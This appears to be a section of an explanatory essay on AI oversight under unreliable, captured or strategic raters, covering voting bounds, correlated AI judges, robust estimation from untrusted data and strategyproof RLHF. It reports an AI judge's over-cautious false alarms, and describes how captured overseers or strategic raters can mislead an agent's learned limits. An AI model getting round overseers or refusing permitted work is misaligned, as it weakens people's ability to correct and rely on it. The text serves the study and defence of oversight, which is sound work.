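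One test used the false claim that *The Hobbit* did not come out on 21 September 1937, so the right label was "refuted". The researchers gave two reviewing models a background text with the wrong date, and both favoured "supported". The system put the probability that "supported" was right at 76 per cent but still consulted a third model, which had not seen the text and looked up the evidence itself. That model restored the right label. The system made no errors over 40 claims, while a version that treated the models as independent made one. That is too few claims to show much about accuracy, and a fixed order of checks did equally well.

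### Captured overseers

An attacker may also take control of some overseers. If *j* captured overseers lie and all the others tell the truth, the agent needs at least 2*j* + 1 overseers in total, so that the honest ones form a majority.

With only 2*j* overseers, the *j* captured ones can answer exactly as honest overseers would if the limit were different. Suppose two overseers answer every question as if the limit were $300, and two as if it were $512. Each pair's answers are consistent, so asking these four more questions can't show which pair is honest. An overseer who lied every time would be easier to catch, because it would deny that $0 is allowed. The 2*j* + 1 overseers needed here resemble the 2*k* + 1 repetitions that protect one question against *k* lies, but *j* counts overseers rather than lies, and a captured overseer can lie any number of times.

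The rule assumes that honest overseers never err. If they err independently 20 per cent of the time, one captured overseer among five raises the majority's error from 6 to 18 per cent, which is hardly better than asking one honest overseer. Two captured overseers raise it to 49 per cent. A panel of nine with one captured overseer does about as well as a panel of five honest ones. Even a very large panel fails once the attacker controls more than 37.5 per cent of it, because the honest overseers' correct answers then make up less than half of the total.

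### More overseers or more questions?

If each answer has an independent chance of being wrong, five answers from one overseer are as informative as one answer from each of five overseers.

Voting on every question is then wasteful. With 1,024 levels and *p* = 0.2, Dereniowski and colleagues' bound for noisy bisection gives an average of 71 answers for 99 per cent reliability. If five overseers vote on each question, the error rate falls to 5.8 per cent and the bound falls to 29 questions, but those questions take 144 answers, about twice as many as without voting. An agent can instead spread the work by putting each question to a different overseer in turn, and still need only 71 answers.

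Extra overseers are worth more than extra questions when errors are persistent, provided that they don't share the first overseer's mistaken belief.

### How often human raters agree

People who rate AI output often disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), experts comparing pieces of professional work agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. Agreement tends to be higher on safety labels. Pairs of experts in *Intent Laundering* (2026) agreed on 82 per cent of responses when choosing between safe and unsafe. Two experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) agreed on 85 per cent of 40 borderline actions by phone-operating agents. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse, and agreed on 85.5 per cent of 27,819 labels.

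Two groups of raters can agree equally often but have different error rates, because disagreement reveals only the errors that raters don't share. If two raters choose between "safe" and "unsafe" and err independently 10 per cent of the time, they agree in 82 per cent of cases. The overseers with the blind spot err twice as often, but any two of them also agree in 82 per cent of cases.

Comparisons between AI and human raters need similar care. *Intent Laundering* treats its AI judge as reliable because it agreed with the majority of three experts on 90 per cent of responses, while individual experts agreed with each other on 82 per cent. But a majority usually makes fewer errors than an individual, so it is easier to agree with. If the experts' errors were independent, a fourth, equally accurate expert would match the majority about 88 per cent of the time. A sample of 100 responses is too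 small to distinguish that from the judge's 90 per cent.

The direction of the disagreement also matters for safety. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people reviewed 152 verdicts by an AI judge, half "safe" and half "unsafe". By their standard, the judge's mistakes were mostly false alarms. The reviewers changed 11 per cent of the "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" but fewer than 2 per cent of the "safe" verdicts to "unsafe".

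Raters sometimes disagree because they apply different rules. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. Although the psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes, only about 27 per cent of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. Disagreement was among the highest on replies about suicide and self-harm.

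One scale measured how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they did not explicitly say that the writer was an AI and not a professional. A second psychiatrist thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's rule. More raters would make the average more stable but would not settle which rule the AI should follow.

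People also share biases, which can go unnoticed when they agree. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a flattering AI about 9 per cent higher in quality than those of a less flattering one. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and let factual errors pass. A larger panel with the same biases would approve the same answers with more confidence.

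### AI judges with the same mistakes

Researchers often measure shared errors by the *effective number of votes*. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, this number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of votes is *n* when errors are uncorrelated and can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. In the blind-spot example, ρ is 0.44, so five overseers count as 1.8 votes and a thousand would count as fewer than 2.3. The formula describes how much averaging reduces variation in the error rate, but it doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right.

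In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge how two sentences are related, for instance whether one follows from the other. Kohli scored their answers against the majority opinion of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine judges amounted to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. The predicted accuracy if their errors had been independent was 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent under independence. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

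Kohli estimates that panels of ten people amount to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of task. That comparison favours people because a human majority sets the reference answers, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct.

Even a very large panel of AI judges helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes. For estimating how human opinion divides on a question, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels, depending on the task, and the trend suggests that adding more similar judges would not raise this above about four. On smaller panels, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but less similar ones slightly improved the panel's accuracy.

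Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The following table shows their results on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. For each pair, judges had to pick the answer that the dataset marks as better.

| Panel | Judges | Average judge right | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 65% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
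| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 68% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, but the correlation between their errors was 0.60, and their majority vote scored slightly worse than the models' individual average. Adding weaker models to the strong ones gave the best majority vote, though with 300 pairs a gap of three or four points could be chance. On a more general dataset, the three-company panel scored 93.3 per cent and the panel of strong and weaker models scored 91.5.

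Some of the correlation among strong judges' errors may come from wrong reference labels in the datasets. When a label is wrong, all the judges that get the case right appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels for their main panel of open models and found little effect. But accurate judges make few real errors, so wrong labels could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

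A panel can help even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations checked labels for online shopping. Together they amounted to only 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed any individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so a new family added more than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, which suggests that buying models from several companies doesn't reliably provide independent judgments.

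### When most raters are unreliable

When half or more of the overseers are captured, voting can't identify the right limit, but the agent can still make a short list that contains it. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies the case where only a fraction α of the data is genuine and an adversary may have chosen the rest.

Suppose 30 of 100 overseers are honest and give limits close to $300, while the other 70 can say anything. Dishonest answers near $300 can shift the estimate only a little, and answers far from $300 form separate groups. At most three separate groups can have 30 members, so the agent can narrow the answers to about three candidates, such as $300, $600 and $900.

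Charikar and colleagues prove that an efficient method can estimate the averages of many features at once by returning a short list in which at least one estimate is close to the truth. That estimate's error is of order σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data and α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. If a quarter of the data is genuine, this is about twice σ. The theorem requires the genuine data to be independent draws from one distribution with limited spread. Honest overseers who follow several incompatible rules, like the psychiatrists, would not meet this condition.

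A few trusted labels can then be enough to identify the right candidate. The number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, because each label can rule out a large share of them. In the example, two truthful answers are enough: whether $450 is too much and, if not, whether $750 is. If the trusted source shares the panel's blind spot, it will confirm the wrong candidate.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the idea to a manager who wants to select the best items from a large collection. A fraction α of the raters is reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Each rater scores a random sample of items, and an algorithm fills in the missing scores by looking for large groups of raters with similar tastes. The manager then scores a few random items and keeps the group that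 agrees best with those scores. Because the manager scores last, the colluding raters can't adapt to the manager's scores.

If the manager wants the best fraction β of the items, with an average quality at most ε below the ideal selection, the work required is of order

1 / (βα³ε⁴) scores from each rater

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) scores from the manager

and the method succeeds with 99 per cent probability. Neither number grows with the size of the collection when there are as many raters as items. Reliable raters must make independent errors and must roughly share the manager's ranking, though they may be harsher or more lenient.

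Only the manager's workload is realistic. With α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the manager scores about 840 items and each rater about 740,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the formula for the raters' workload can probably be improved, while the manager's is already close to the best possible. The guarantee also has a weakness for safety, because it covers only average quality. If permitted items have quality 1 and forbidden items have quality 0, a tolerance of 0.1 allows up to a tenth of the selection to be forbidden even when a selection with no forbidden items is possible, and an adversary would choose the most harmful forbidden items.

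### Raters who want to steer the model

Some overseers misreport because they want the agent to follow their own preferences. Suppose five overseers want limits of $200, $250, $300, $350 and $400, and the agent adopts the average, $300. The overseer who wants $400 can claim to want $900, which raises the average to $400. If the agent uses the median instead, the same claim leaves the limit at $300. Majority voting on threshold questions also produces the median, so there is good protection against exaggeration when the choice lies on a single scale.

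That protection disappears when preferences are more complicated. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can make one existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

Under a *strategyproof* method, no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any such method may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. All the other raters may want the opposite of what that voter wants, and both of the fixed options may be nearly worthless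 to everyone.

The proposed remedy estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for every feature, and chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. It assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the AI can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption rarely holds in practice, since a more cautious answer is often less helpful. Under these assumptions, a rater gains less from lying as each rater labels more comparisons. The bound on the policy's shortfall has one term that falls as the number of raters increases and another that grows in proportion to that number. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of raters, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

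Raters with different aims may still agree about safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each person's preferences combine a personal goal with a shared penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty is more than twice the largest total reward a personal goal can give, everyone prefers any safe course of action to any unsafe one. A reward model trained on enough comparisons learns this preference.

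The model also learns the goals of whoever supplies the most data. In one simulation, the largest group wanted an agent to stand still and contributed ten times as much data as the others. The reward model ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour but overvalued standing still. Lin and Brown avoid this by learning a set of safe skills from the crowd's preferences, then training the agent to combine those skills for a new task. In their simulations, their method greatly reduced unsafe behaviour without any explicit safety signal.

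Their method depends on the shared rule being correct. If everyone overlooks the same danger, no comparison in the data penalises it, and the supposedly safe skills may include it. If raters disagree about what is dangerous, as the psychiatrists did, they don't share the common penalty that the theorem assumes.
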